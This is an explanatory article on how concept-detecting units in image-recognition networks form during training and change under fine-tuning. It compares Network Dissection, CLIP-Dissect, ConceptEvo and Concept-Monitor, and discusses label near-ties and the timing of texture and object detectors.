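# How concept-detecting units form during training and change under fine-tuning in vision networks

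## Units, concepts and the datasets that train them

A concept-detecting unit is a small part of an image-recognition network that responds strongly to one recognisable thing, such as a dog, a lamp or a snowy mountain, and weakly to most other things. These units form during training without anyone programming them, often on a task that doesn't mention the thing they detect. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) found units for lamps, people and buildings in a network trained using only the names of places as labels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming of units, which lets researchers name every unit in a layer repeatedly during training and track how the names appear, settle or change.

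### Units and activation maps

Most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision from about 2012 until transformers displaced them around 2021. A convolutional network is a stack of layers, each containing a set of filters. A filter is a small block of numbers, called weights, that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is high where that patch of the image resembles the filter's pattern and low elsewhere.

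*Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a 5 × 5 filter applied to a 32 × 32 colour image. The filter has 75 weights, 25 for each of the three colour channels. It fits into 28 × 28 positions, so it produces a 28 × 28 grid of numbers called an activation map. Six filters produce six maps, and each filter in the next layer slides over all six together. First-layer filters usually end up matching edges and colour contrasts, while deeper ones tend to match larger structures such as eyes or letters.

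A unit is one of these channels, the filter along with its map. The map has a value at every position, so it shows where in the picture the unit responds and how strongly, and Network Dissection depends on this. In a transformer, the nearest equivalent is one neuron of an MLP layer, the fully connected block that follows each attention step. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), for example, counts any single-valued function of the input as a unit, including directions that mix many channels, which are more often called "features". A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic.

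The founding experiments repeatedly use AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2012. The last of its five convolutional layers, conv5, has 256 units, each with a 13 × 13 activation map. The early studies concentrate on this layer because it has the most concept detectors, so many of their counts are out of 256.

### Training, checkpoints and fine-tuning

Training from scratch starts with random weights. The network receives a batch of labelled images and outputs a score for every class. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error, and the training program makes those changes. Each batch and the update that follows it make up one iteration, and an epoch is one full pass through the training images. Bau and colleagues used batches of 256 images, so an epoch on a dataset of 2.4 million images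 takes about 9,500 iterations, and their baseline run of 300,000 iterations lasted a little over 30 epochs.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Researchers can load it later to examine the network as it was then. A unit, such as unit 74 of conv5, keeps the same position and connections across checkpoints, and only the weights on those connections change.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a new dataset or task, using the same procedure but starting from learned weights instead of random ones. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* lists the usual variants: changing all the existing weights, changing only some (typically those in the layers nearest the output), or adding new layers on top. A network that moves from 1,000 object classes to 365 scene classes needs a new output layer in any case, because the number of outputs must change. The convolutional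 units stay in place, so researchers can examine how a particular dog detector changed after the network was trained on scenes such as kitchens and coastlines.

### ImageNet and Places

The version of ImageNet that these studies use has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 object classes, many of them animals. Places is its scene-centred counterpart. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (*Places*, 2016) started from a list of scene words that can complete a phrase such as "I am in a place", gathered about 60 million candidate pictures from search engines, and paid workers to judge whether each picture showed the scene. The finished database has over 10 million images in 434 categories. One subset, Places205, has 2.4 million training images in 205 scene classes. Another, Places365, has 365 classes and, by the count in the dissection papers, 1.6 million images, although Zhou and colleagues give 1,803,460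 for the standard training set.

An ImageNet label names an object in the picture, while a Places label names the scene as a whole. For example, "elevator" is an object in ImageNet, but in Places it can mean the elevator door, the interior or the lobby, depending on where the observer stands. A Places image of a bedroom is labeled only "bedroom", with no label for the bed in it.

### Network Dissection, step by step

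Network Dissection finds out what a unit responds to by using images in which people have already marked where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues assembled these probe images from five existing datasets and called the collection Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories: objects, scenes, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

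The procedure involves no further training. The program runs every Broden image through the network and records each unit's activation map. It then finds the level that each unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions across all images. A 13 × 13 map has 169 positions, so 0.5% is less than one position per image on average, but in practice the strong responses cluster and many images contain none. Next, the program enlarges the coarse map to the size of the annotations by smooth interpolation and keeps only the regions above the unit's threshold. These regions form a mask that shows where the unit is most active.

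The score compares that mask with the annotators' outline of a concept. It is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the mask of unit $k$ on image $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labeled $c$, and the bars denote pixel counts. The sums run over all images with at least one label of the same category as $c$, so the program adds up the pixels across these images and then divides once.

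For example, if there are three probe images of 40,000 pixels each, a unit's 0.5% allowance is 600 pixels across all three.

| Image | Unit's active pixels | "Car" pixels | Overlap | Covered by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 450 | 900 | 300 | 1,050 |
| Harbour | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Car park | 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 600 | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |

The IoU for "car" is 300 / 2,000, or 0.15. If roads cover 15,000 pixels in the same three images and 200 of the unit's active pixels fall on them, the IoU for "road" is 200 / 15,400, or about 0.013. The program repeats this calculation for every concept, and the highest-scoring one becomes the unit's top label, in this case "car". If the top score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector.

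Large concepts can only reach low scores under this rule. If all 600 active pixels had fallen on road, the score would have been 600 / 15,000, exactly 0.04, and the unit would still not have counted as a road detector. The 0.5% threshold therefore favours labels for smaller and more specific things. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested other thresholds in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the original paper. With looser thresholds, more units received generic labels such as colours and textures. Two units that pick out paintings and horses at the tight threshold were both labelled "brown" at a loose one.

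A cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks, because a 13 × 13 map has to trace an object's outline to get a high IoU. The units that Bau and colleagues chose to show on the method's website score between 0.058 and 0.293. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit with an IoU of only 0.09 for airplanes. A simple threshold on that unit's peak activation told ImageNet's airplane classes from its other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. The 2020 scores are not strictly comparable with those of 2017, because the revised method keeps the top 1% of activations, replaces hand annotation with a segmentation model and covers 1,825 concepts. For the 2017 method, Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but leaves the ranking of networks stable. This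 is reassuring for comparisons between networks, but less so for a single unit whose score is near the cut-off.

Researchers usually summarise a whole layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of distinct concepts that have at least one detector. A layer with fifteen dog detectors and one car detector has sixteen detectors but two unique detectors. The count measures variety, and it favours wide layers because they have more units that could match a concept.

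Bau and colleagues tested the automatic labels by asking paid raters whether a given phrase described most of the image patches that excited a unit. They included only units that people could interpret. At conv5 the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by other people. At conv1 the figures were 37% and 82%, so labels in the early layers are much less reliable. Some errors come from the vocabulary. A unit for the corner of a room has no matching Broden concept, and a unit for the legs of wooden stools may overlap too little with "chair" to receive that label. The method also can't detect a group of units that represent a concept jointly.

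### CLIP-Dissect

Later studies often use *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), which needs no pixel annotations. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions that can score how well any word fits any picture. CLIP first scores every probe image against every word in a list, by default 20,000 common English words. The program then runs the same images through the network under study and records each unit's average activation on each image. It gives each unit the word whose scores best match these activations, with most weight on the images that activate the unit strongly. The probe images can be any unlabelled collection, the word list can be changed, and the method also works on vision transformers. In a test on output units of a scene network, the correct label for each unit was the name of its class. With both methods using Broden's concepts, CLIP-Dissect found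 the exact name for 58% of the units tested and Network Dissection for 44%. In a human evaluation of 500 randomly chosen units, the descriptions were a good match about 65% of the time. However, averaging over a unit's activation map discards where in the image the unit responded, and Oikarinen and Weng note that the method sometimes returns a higher-level concept than the unit warrants.

### Why scene labels produce object detectors

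A network trained to classify scenes can develop a lamp detector even though "lamp" is not one of its training labels. Zhou and colleagues (2014) argued that this happens because scenes consist of objects, and the same objects recur across many scenes in loose arrangements, so detecting objects is an efficient intermediate step toward identifying the scene. They tested this by deleting objects from pictures one at a time, always choosing the object that mattered least to the correct scene's score, and stopping just before the network misclassified the picture. The bed remained in 87% of the bedroom pictures.

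They also examined which objects acquire units. An object's usefulness for classifying scenes predicted its number of units better than its frequency in the images did. The number of units correlated at 0.84 with the number of scene classes for which the object is the single most informative clue, and at 0.54 with frequency. This evidence comes from one network, and 115 of its 256 last-layer units detected no object, so textures or other cues may also contribute to classification. But the same architecture trained on ImageNet gave a consistent result. It had 15 units for dogs, as one would expect of a task with so many animals to tell apart.

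If the task largely determines which objects a network's units detect, the units' labels should change when the task changes, and they must also have developed during the first training run. Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect each describe a network at a single checkpoint. If either method is applied to two checkpoints, it may label the same unit "road" at the first and "car" at the second. The labels alone don't show whether the unit now responds to something different or whether two concepts with close scores switched rank.

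## How a unit's concept is followed from checkpoint to checkpoint

Researchers follow a unit's concept through training in three main ways. The oldest is to run Network Dissection at every checkpoint and compare the labels. Two later tools, ConceptEvo and Concept-Monitor, give each unit a position on a map of concepts, so a change of concept appears as movement across the map. A group at Georgia Tech posted ConceptEvo in 2022 and published it in 2023. A group at UC San Diego released Concept-Monitor in 2023.

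### Repeated dissection

Researchers follow a unit's concept through training by applying the same dissection procedure to each checkpoint and recording the units' labels and scores. Bau and colleagues did this at 20 checkpoints for conv5 of their baseline network, an AlexNet trained on Places205. The first checkpoint comes after a single iteration, when the weights are still almost random, and the last after 2,400,818. The iteration number roughly doubles from one checkpoint to the next, so ten of the 20 fall within the first 1,108 iterations.

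In a 2017 workshop paper, *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba plotted results like these in two ways. For a whole layer, they plotted the number of unique detectors in each category (objects, parts, textures and so on) against the training iteration, with the network's accuracy underneath. For a single unit, they plotted the IoU of its top concept and wrote the names of the intermediate concepts along the curve. A switch in top concept therefore appears as a change of name, and the second-best concept's score isn't shown.

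The layer plot uses unique detectors because the total number of detectors hides most of the change during training. MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the unit labels at iteration 12,164, when ten of the 88 detectors were for grass, ten for snowy mountains and nine for sky. By iteration 1,200,818, according to MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, the number of detectors had risen only from 88 to 102, while the number of concepts had risen from 29 to 64. Concepts are counted by category as well as by name, so "skyscraper" the object and "skyscraper" the scene are two concepts.

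An IoU curve also depends on whether the activation threshold stays fixed during training. Zhou and colleagues derive each unit's threshold from its own activations, and the code released by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treats each checkpoint as a separate network, so the threshold is recomputed at each one. If all of a unit's activations doubled between two checkpoints, its threshold would double too, and its mask and scores would stay the same. The curve therefore shows where in the images a unit responds most, but not how strongly.

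Recomputing each unit's threshold at every checkpoint makes scores easier to compare across checkpoints, because the mask always covers about the same total area and a concept's highest possible IoU doesn't change. With a fixed threshold, a unit whose activations grew would get a larger mask, and larger masks favour generic labels such as colours. The disadvantage of recomputing is that every unit gets a mask at every checkpoint, however weak its responses are. All 256 units therefore have a top label even after one iteration, and only the 0.04 IoU cut-off separates real detectors from chance matches.

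The fixed vocabulary is another limitation, because a unit that becomes more specific can look the same on the plot as one that has lost its concept. Suppose a chair detector narrows during training until it responds only to the legs of wooden stools, which the vocabulary doesn't include. Its IoU for "chair" falls, no other concept's IoU rises to replace it, and the unit may drop below the cut-off.

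### ConceptEvo: a map built from shared images

ConceptEvo, from *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023), describes a unit by the images that activate it most, without using a list of concepts. It treats two units as similar if they share many of those images.

The procedure starts with a fully trained reference network, called the base model. For each of its units, the program searches a random 10% of ImageNet, or about 120,000 images, for the ten that produce the highest peak in the unit's activation map. For each image, it lists the units that have this image in their top ten, shuffles the list and takes neighbouring units as pairs. It repeats the shuffling many times, so units with several images in common appear as a pair more often.

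Every unit then gets a vector of 30 numbers, random at first. Training adjusts the vectors so that paired units have a large inner product, which means that their vectors point in similar directions, while randomly chosen units have a small one. For a pair of units $n$ and $m$, the program minimises

$$-\log \sigma(v_n \cdot v_m) - \sum_{r} \log\bigl(1 - \sigma(v_n \cdot v_r)\bigr) - \sum_{r} \log\bigl(1 - \sigma(v_m \cdot v_r)\bigr)$$

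where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $r$ runs over three randomly drawn units. Word2Vec, a well-known method for turning words into vectors, uses a similar approach. A polysemantic unit forms pairs with several groups of units, and its vector ends up somewhere between them.

So far the map covers only the base model. Repeating the training separately for another checkpoint would not give a comparable map, because the formula depends only on inner products, which stay the same if the whole space rotates. Park and colleagues found this problem in NeuroCartography, an earlier method from the same group. When they applied it to one epoch at a time, the units for cars flipped, rotated and shifted across the map between epochs.

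ConceptEvo solves this by using the images as a bridge, since every network can process the same images. The program learns a vector $v_x$ for each image $x$, chosen so that the average over a unit's top images comes as close as possible to the vector that the unit already has:

$$v'_n = \frac{1}{|X_n|} \sum_{x \in X_n} v_x$$

Here $X_n$ is the set of top images for unit $n$. Once the image vectors exist, the program can place a unit from any checkpoint of any network on the map by finding its ten top images and averaging their vectors. If a unit's top images change from car wheels to dog faces, the unit moves from the map's car-wheel region to its dog-face region. The movement is gradual because replacing one of the ten images moves the unit by only a tenth of the distance between the old and new images' vectors.

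Placing all the units of a new checkpoint on the map takes less than an hour on one graphics processor. Training ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, for one epoch takes 1.56 hours, so a researcher can update the map while training continues.

Park and colleagues recruited 260 participants online to find out whether neighbours on the map look alike to people. Each participant completed nine tasks. In each task, they saw six units, each represented by nine image patches, and chose the ones that seemed to belong together. Five units came from either one cluster on the map or a hand-picked baseline group, and the sixth was a random intruder. The participants didn't know that there might be an intruder.

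Park and colleagues scored the participants' answers by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was 0.90 for clusters within the base model and 0.86 for clusters that mixed units from different networks and epochs. The participants also wrote short descriptions of the groups. The average sentence similarity between descriptions of the same group was 0.40 within the base model and 0.38 across networks and epochs. It was 0.455 for hand-picked groups and 0.28 for unrelated descriptions.

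The small drop from 0.90 to 0.86 is good evidence that the image bridge works for broad concepts, but the test is easier than tracking a unit. A random intruder among five dog units is usually easy to spot, so success is only weak evidence that the map can separate dogs from cats, or a whole dog from a dog's head. The participants also did not judge whether a unit that moved on the map had changed by a corresponding amount.

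The map is also limited by its base model, because only images in the top ten of some base unit get a vector directly. A new unit with none of these among its top images has no position. Park and colleagues used the 10% sample partly to make such gaps rarer, since units' top images overlap more when they come from a smaller pool. They also give each uncovered image an indirect vector by pairing it with other images that strongly activate the same base units.

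The indirect vectors fill the gaps, but they depend on what the base model responds to. If the base model has units for water in general but none for waterfalls, a waterfall detector in another network will probably be placed near the water units, and a change from "water" to "waterfall" will hardly show. This matters for a network that moves from ImageNet to Places, because a base model trained only on objects may have no units for some scene concepts that appear later.

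The map is also unlabeled, so a person has to look at the image patches in each region and decide what they have in common.

### Concept-Monitor: a map built from words

In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) objected to the manual naming and to having to retrain the map whenever the base model or the probe images change. Concept-Monitor uses words as the map's fixed points, so it needs no base model and no training of its own.

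A labelling method first scores each unit against every word in a vocabulary. This is usually CLIP-Dissect, but the IoU scores of Network Dissection work too. CLIP's text encoder, which turns text into vectors, then gives each word a position, with related words close together. The position of unit $n$ is a weighted average of the word positions:

$$u_n = \sum_i \lambda_i^n f(w_i), \qquad \lambda_i^n = \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}_i^n / T}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}_j^n / T}}$$

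Here $\mathrm{sim}_i^n$ is the unit's score for word $w_i$, and $f(w_i)$ is the word's vector. A softmax converts the scores into weights $\lambda_i^n$ that add up to 1, with higher-scoring words getting more weight.

The temperature $T$ controls how much the top-scoring word outweighs the others. Suppose a unit scores 0.20 for "stairs" and 0.19 for "escalator". At a temperature of 0.01, "stairs" gets 2.7 times the weight of "escalator", so both words affect the unit's position. At 0.001, it gets about 22,000 times the weight, and the unit sits almost exactly on "stairs". At 0.5, most words in the vocabulary get nearly equal weight, so all the units crowd near the centre of the vocabulary. Khan and colleagues chose 0.01 for their main study because the map changed most over training at that setting.

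The right temperature depends on the scale of the scores, so a setting that works for one labelling method may fail for another. With Network Dissection, a detector might have an IoU of 0.05 for its top concept and close to zero for the other 1,196. At a temperature of 0.01, the top concept gets 148 times the weight of any other, but the others together outweigh it by about eight to one, so the unit's position is a poor indicator of what it detects.

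Khan and colleagues also turned the map into a measure of how many different concepts a layer covers. They choose a set of anchors, which are words that a good network might be expected to represent, and usually take all the Broden labels. The anchor distance is

$$d_{\mathrm{anchor}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{A}|} \min_j \lVert u_j - f(a_i) \rVert_2$$

The program measures the distance from each anchor $a_i$ to its nearest unit, then averages these distances over all the anchors. A low average means that most of the concepts have some unit nearby. Only the nearest unit counts, so fifteen dog detectors lower the average no more than the closest of them would alone. The measure is similar to the number of unique detectors, but it has no cut-off, so a unit that nearly matches a concept still counts in part. The average was 0.38 for a normally trained network and 0.47 for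 one that had failed to learn because its learning rate was too high.

Like any total for a layer, the anchor distance doesn't show which unit detects which concept, because two units could swap concepts without changing it.

A unit's path on the map can also depend on the labelling method. Khan and colleagues followed three units of a scene network and repeated the analysis with a vocabulary of 20,000 common English words, with Network Dissection, and with MILAN, a program that writes short descriptions of units. The paths agreed in every case but one. Unit 373 ended up near the "texture" anchor with the other methods but moved away from it with Network Dissection, which labelled the unit "amphitheatre". The network was the same each time, so this difference came entirely from the labelling.

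A word missing from the vocabulary causes a different error on this map than in repeated dissection. A unit's position is always an average of words in the vocabulary, so a unit that detects something outside the vocabulary is still placed among the words that fit it best. The map alone doesn't distinguish such a unit from one that responds to several of those words.

### Gaps between checkpoints

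All three methods examine a network only at its checkpoints, so if a unit changes its concept and changes back between two of them, the methods miss it. The doubling schedule of Bau and colleagues has many checkpoints early in training, when the weights change fastest, but few later on. The last two are 1.2 million iterations apart, which is more than 120 passes through the training images.

The later studies also rely on few checkpoints. Khan and colleagues illustrate normal training with three, taken after the first epoch, at epoch 10 and at epoch 39. When Park and colleagues tested which changes of concept affect a network's predictions, they compared epochs 5, 21 and 207 of one network, where its training accuracy was closest to 25%, 50% and 75%. This is a sensible way to space checkpoints, but it leaves 186 epochs between the last two.

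More frequent checkpoints can reveal intermediate concepts that a comparison of the start and end would miss. In a network trained on ImageNet and then on Places, Zhou and colleagues recorded unit 15 as a detector for white dogs at the start and for waterfalls at the end. At checkpoints in between, its top label was "white" and then "crystalline."

### Near-ties and small changes at the cut-off

Even with frequent checkpoints, a unit's top label can change when the unit has changed little, because the scores of its top two concepts can be very close.

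Take an invented unit and 300 probe images of 40,000 pixels each. The unit's mask covers 0.5% of the total, which is 60,000 pixels. Annotators have marked 45,000 pixels as "fence" and another 45,000 as "railing". At one checkpoint, the mask overlaps the fences by 5,095 pixels and the railings by 4,905. The IoU for "fence" is

$$\frac{5{,}095}{60{,}000 + 45{,}000 - 5{,}095} = 0.051$$

and the same calculation gives 0.049 for "railing". By the next checkpoint, 190 pixels of the mask have moved from fences to railings. The two scores change places, and the unit's top label switches from "fence" to "railing", although 99.7% of its mask is exactly where it was.

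The table sets this unit beside a second invented unit that really did change.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| **Near-tie:** IoU for "fence" | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| IoU for "railing" | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| "Fence" minus "railing" | +0.002 | −0.002 |
| Top label | fence | railing |
| **Real change:** IoU for "fence" | 0.110 | 0.030 |
| IoU for "railing" | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| "Fence" minus "railing" | +0.090 | −0.070 |
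| Top label | fence | railing |

A record of top labels contains the same switch for both units. Concept-Monitor handles the near-tie between two words better if the researcher uses its map instead of its labels. At a temperature of 0.01, the words' relative weights go from 55:45 to 45:55, so the unit barely moves on the map. ConceptEvo assigns no labels, and the unit stays in place as long as its top ten images stay the same.

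The published unit lists contain several probable near-ties. MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* covers the baseline network at iteration 2,400,818. Of the 102 units that were detectors at iteration 1,200,818, six have a different top label in this later list. Four of the six have the same score to two decimal places and a closely related label:

| Unit | Iteration 1,200,818 | Iteration 2,400,818 | IoU at both |
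|---|---|---|---|
| 138 | mountain snowy (scene) | mountain (object) | 0.14 |
| 158 | banded | lined | 0.06 |
| 231 | sofa | seat cushion | 0.05 |
| 135 | honeycombed | grid | 0.05 |

The lists show only the top-scoring concept, so we can't confirm from them that the second-best concept scored close to it. But unit 138 is unlikely to have stopped responding to snowy mountains and started responding to mountains. Unit 204's top label was "ceiling" at iteration 12,164, "road" at 1,200,818 and "ceiling" again at 2,400,818, with a score of 0.05 or 0.06 each time. A unit that returns to an old label may have been responding to both concepts throughout.

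Top labels are even less stable among units below the cut-off. Of the 154 units that were not detectors at iteration 1,200,818, 30 (19%) had a different top label at the later checkpoint, compared with 6% of the detectors. A study that counts every change of top label regardless of the cut-off will therefore include many changes between poor matches.

The cut-off can also make a detector seem to appear or vanish. Between the same two checkpoints, six units drop out of the detector count and three join it, though all nine keep their top label. Four of the six that drop out have a rounded IoU of 0.04 in both lists, so their scores may have changed by less than 0.01. Two of those four were the network's only detectors for waterfalls and airport terminals, so both concepts disappear from the count of unique detectors.

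A study can distinguish a real change in a unit's concept from a near-tie by reporting how far the top concept leads the next one and plotting the scores of the same few concepts at every checkpoint. In a real change, one concept's score falls as the other's rises and a wide gap opens between them, whereas near-tied scores stay close even when their curves cross. The study can then count a switch only when the new concept leads by a stated margin and keeps its lead at the next checkpoint.

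The original code saves part of what this requires. For each unit, its output file lists the best-scoring concept in each of the six categories, along with the score. A separate script applies the cut-off later, when it draws the plots. The baseline network's file could therefore be used to resolve the case of unit 138, where the two candidate concepts are a scene and an object, and that of unit 231, where they are an object and a part. It couldn't be used to compare "banded" and "lined", because both are textures and the file keeps only the best-scoring texture for each unit. Saving all 1,197 scores for all 256 units would take about 300,000 numbers per checkpoint, or a little over a megabyte.

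## When concept detectors appear in training from scratch

In the AlexNet that Bau and colleagues trained on Places205, object and part detectors begin to appear at about 10,000 iterations, which is slightly more than one pass through the dataset and about 3% of the standard 300,000-iteration run.

### Detector counts in AlexNet

Zhou and colleagues plotted the layer's detectors and the network's validation accuracy against iterations on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, the interval from 10,000 to 100,000 iterations is as wide as the one from 1 to 10, so a rise that looks steep may have taken most of the run.

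In MIT CSAIL's unit lists for the same network, conv5 already had 86% as many detectors at iteration 12,164 as at iteration 1,200,818, but they covered fewer than half as many concepts. Most of the layer's detectors therefore formed early in training, while the variety of concepts kept growing for much longer.

Bau and colleagues also kept training to 2.4 million iterations, eight times the usual length. In the second half of this run, the numbers of detectors and concepts each fell by three. Since several of the lost detectors had been right at the cut-off, this looks more like levelling off than a real decline.

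The figure of 10,000 iterations is approximate. On the doubling schedule, the checkpoint before 12,164 probably falls between 5,000 and 6,000, and the plot can't show when the detectors formed between those two checkpoints. The 10,000 figure also covers only objects and parts. Zhou and colleagues found a unit that detected snowy mountains, which Broden classes as a scene, as early as iteration 2,446.

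Bau and colleagues trained the network three more times from different random starting weights to see how much the results depended on them. All three runs reached about 50.0% accuracy, with similar numbers of detectors and unique detectors. This makes the final counts fairly trustworthy, though it doesn't show that the detectors appeared at the same time in each run.

Changes to the training method had a larger effect. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, accuracy was 49.2% and the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. With batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, accuracy rose to 50.5% but the number of detectors fell sharply. Bau and colleagues suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for training to spread a concept over several units. Since the most accurate of these networks had unusually few detectors, detector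 counts and accuracy can rise together during training without one depending on the other.

### Three snapshots of a ResNet-18

Khan and colleagues used Concept-Monitor to examine a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, as it learned to classify scenes. To save time, they trained it on 1,000 images from each of the 365 classes in Places365. It reached 47.5% accuracy after 40 epochs. They took snapshots at epochs 0, 10 and 39, counting from zero, so the epoch 0 snapshot shows the network after one full pass through the images.

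Khan and colleagues report that at epoch 0 all the units detected low-level features such as lines, patterns and textures. In the last of the network's four stages, none of the units that passed the cut-off had an object or scene label, and the units clustered around the word "texture" on the concept map. By epoch 10 they had spread out. Two of the three units that Khan and colleagues followed closely had reached their final concepts by then and kept them for the remaining 30 epochs. At the end of training, the earlier stages had more texture and colour units than the last stage.

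### The dispute over textures

These results seem to conflict with those for AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that units move from one category of concept to another during training, and they say that conv5 units do not become texture or material detectors before becoming object or part detectors. But on the Network Dissection project page, Bau and colleagues describe units that change from detecting low-level patterns or visually simple concepts, such as roads, to detecting more complex ones, such as cars.

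The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | AlexNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2.4 million | 365,000 |
| Iterations per epoch | about 9,400 | about 1,430 |
| Checkpoints | 20, from the first iteration | 3, from the end of the first epoch |
| Main labelling method | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
| What the method scores | overlap with the strongest 0.5% of responses | average response to each image |
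| Batch normalisation | no | yes |

The findings conflict less when the snapshots are compared by training iteration. Khan and colleagues found no object detectors in their first ResNet-18 snapshot, at about 1,430 iterations, when AlexNet had none either. Their second snapshot, at about 15,700 iterations, did have them, so they appeared somewhere in between, which is consistent with the 10,000 iterations for AlexNet. The comparison is rough because networks with different architectures and learning rates learn different amounts per iteration.

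The way Broden sorts its concepts may explain why AlexNet seems to have skipped the texture stage. The timing of the checkpoints doesn't explain it, since Bau and colleagues had about ten before iteration 1,430. At iteration 12,164, a third of AlexNet's detectors were for grass, sky or snowy mountains. Broden classes grass, sky and roads as objects, but a unit can detect much of the grass and sky in photographs from colour and fine texture alone. If a unit responds first to smooth grey surfaces and later to cars, its label changes from "road" to "car" but its category remains "object". Units could then start with something simpler, as the project page says, without changing category, as Zhou and colleagues say they don't.

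The cut-off could also hide simple detectors, especially those for colours, because concepts that cover many pixels can reach only low IoU scores. If each of Broden's eleven colours covered an eleventh of all pixels, a perfect detector for one of them would score only 0.055, and a unit with more than about a quarter of its mask on other colours would fall below the cut-off. An early layer full of rough colour detectors could therefore appear to have almost no detectors in the AlexNet plots.

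Textures don't face this obstacle, because each of Broden's 47 textures covers a small share of the texture images. Their scores are less certain for another reason, which is that an average texture has only 140 images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived a margin of error for scores measured on a limited set of probe images. For IoU it is

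$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of images in which the unit is active or the concept is present, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a larger error. If a texture appears in 140 images and a unit is active in 300 others, the 95% margin is 0.065, which is wider than the distance from zero to the cut-off. This is a worst-case bound that treats each image as one yes-or-no observation, and the error in pixel counts is probably smaller. Still, a texture score of 0.03 in one experiment and 0.05 in another would be weak evidence of a difference between the networks.

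CLIP-Dissect probably has the opposite bias. It averages a unit's activation over the whole image, so a moderate response everywhere can count for more than a strong response to one small object. A single pattern fills each of Broden's texture images, so a half-trained unit that responds to any sharp contrast would have some of its highest averages on these images and would probably get a label like "zigzagged". One of the three tracked units had that label at epoch 0.

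Khan and colleagues report consistent observations when they repeat the analysis with Network Dissection and MILAN, which is evidence that CLIP-Dissect alone does not explain their results. But for these repeats they mainly describe the units starting close together on the map and then spreading out. Units that detected nothing in particular would also start close together, near the centre of the map, which is where the units started in the MILAN version. Khan and colleagues varied the cut-off only for the fully trained network, so they did not test whether the texture stage at epoch 0 depends on it.

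Architecture may also have contributed. Residual connections in a ResNet add a block's input directly to its output, so a simple feature from an early layer can reach the last stage almost unchanged. AlexNet has no such connections. Batch normalisation is a less convincing explanation. It reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, but ResNet-152, which also uses it, had more unique detectors than any other architecture Zhou and colleagues compared. Running both labelling methods on both networks at the same iterations would distinguish between these explanations.

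### Evidence from interpretability scores and features

A measurement that doesn't require labeling units also suggests that simple detectors come first. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) scored how easy a unit is to understand. Their score imitates a test in which a person sees some images that activate the unit strongly and some that activate it weakly, then has to say which of two new images activates it more.

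In the automated version, a program called DreamSim, whose makers trained it to match human judgements of similarity, compares the images. For each new image, the method calculates its average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If this difference is $\Delta_+$ for the image that really does activate the unit more and $\Delta_-$ for the other, the probability of a correct answer is

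$$p = \sigma\bigl(\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ again keeps the result between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to human answers. The unit's score is the average over 20 such pairs, and guessing would give 0.5. Across individual units, the scores correlated at 0.80 with those of human participants, close to the 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and scored its units after each epoch. The untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units depended on colour. The average score jumped to about 0.93 during the first epoch, then fell for the rest of training while accuracy rose. Most of the jump came from the later layers, and the earliest layers didn't improve in that epoch.

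Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first develops detectors for colours and simple shapes because these give quick gains. Blue in an image, for instance, makes a fish slightly more likely. More complex detectors that people find harder to recognise would then replace them. Example images for the units whose scores fell most fit this explanation. The score can't confirm it, since a colour detector and a dog detector can be equally easy to predict, and a unit's score might also fall because the unit becomes polysemantic.

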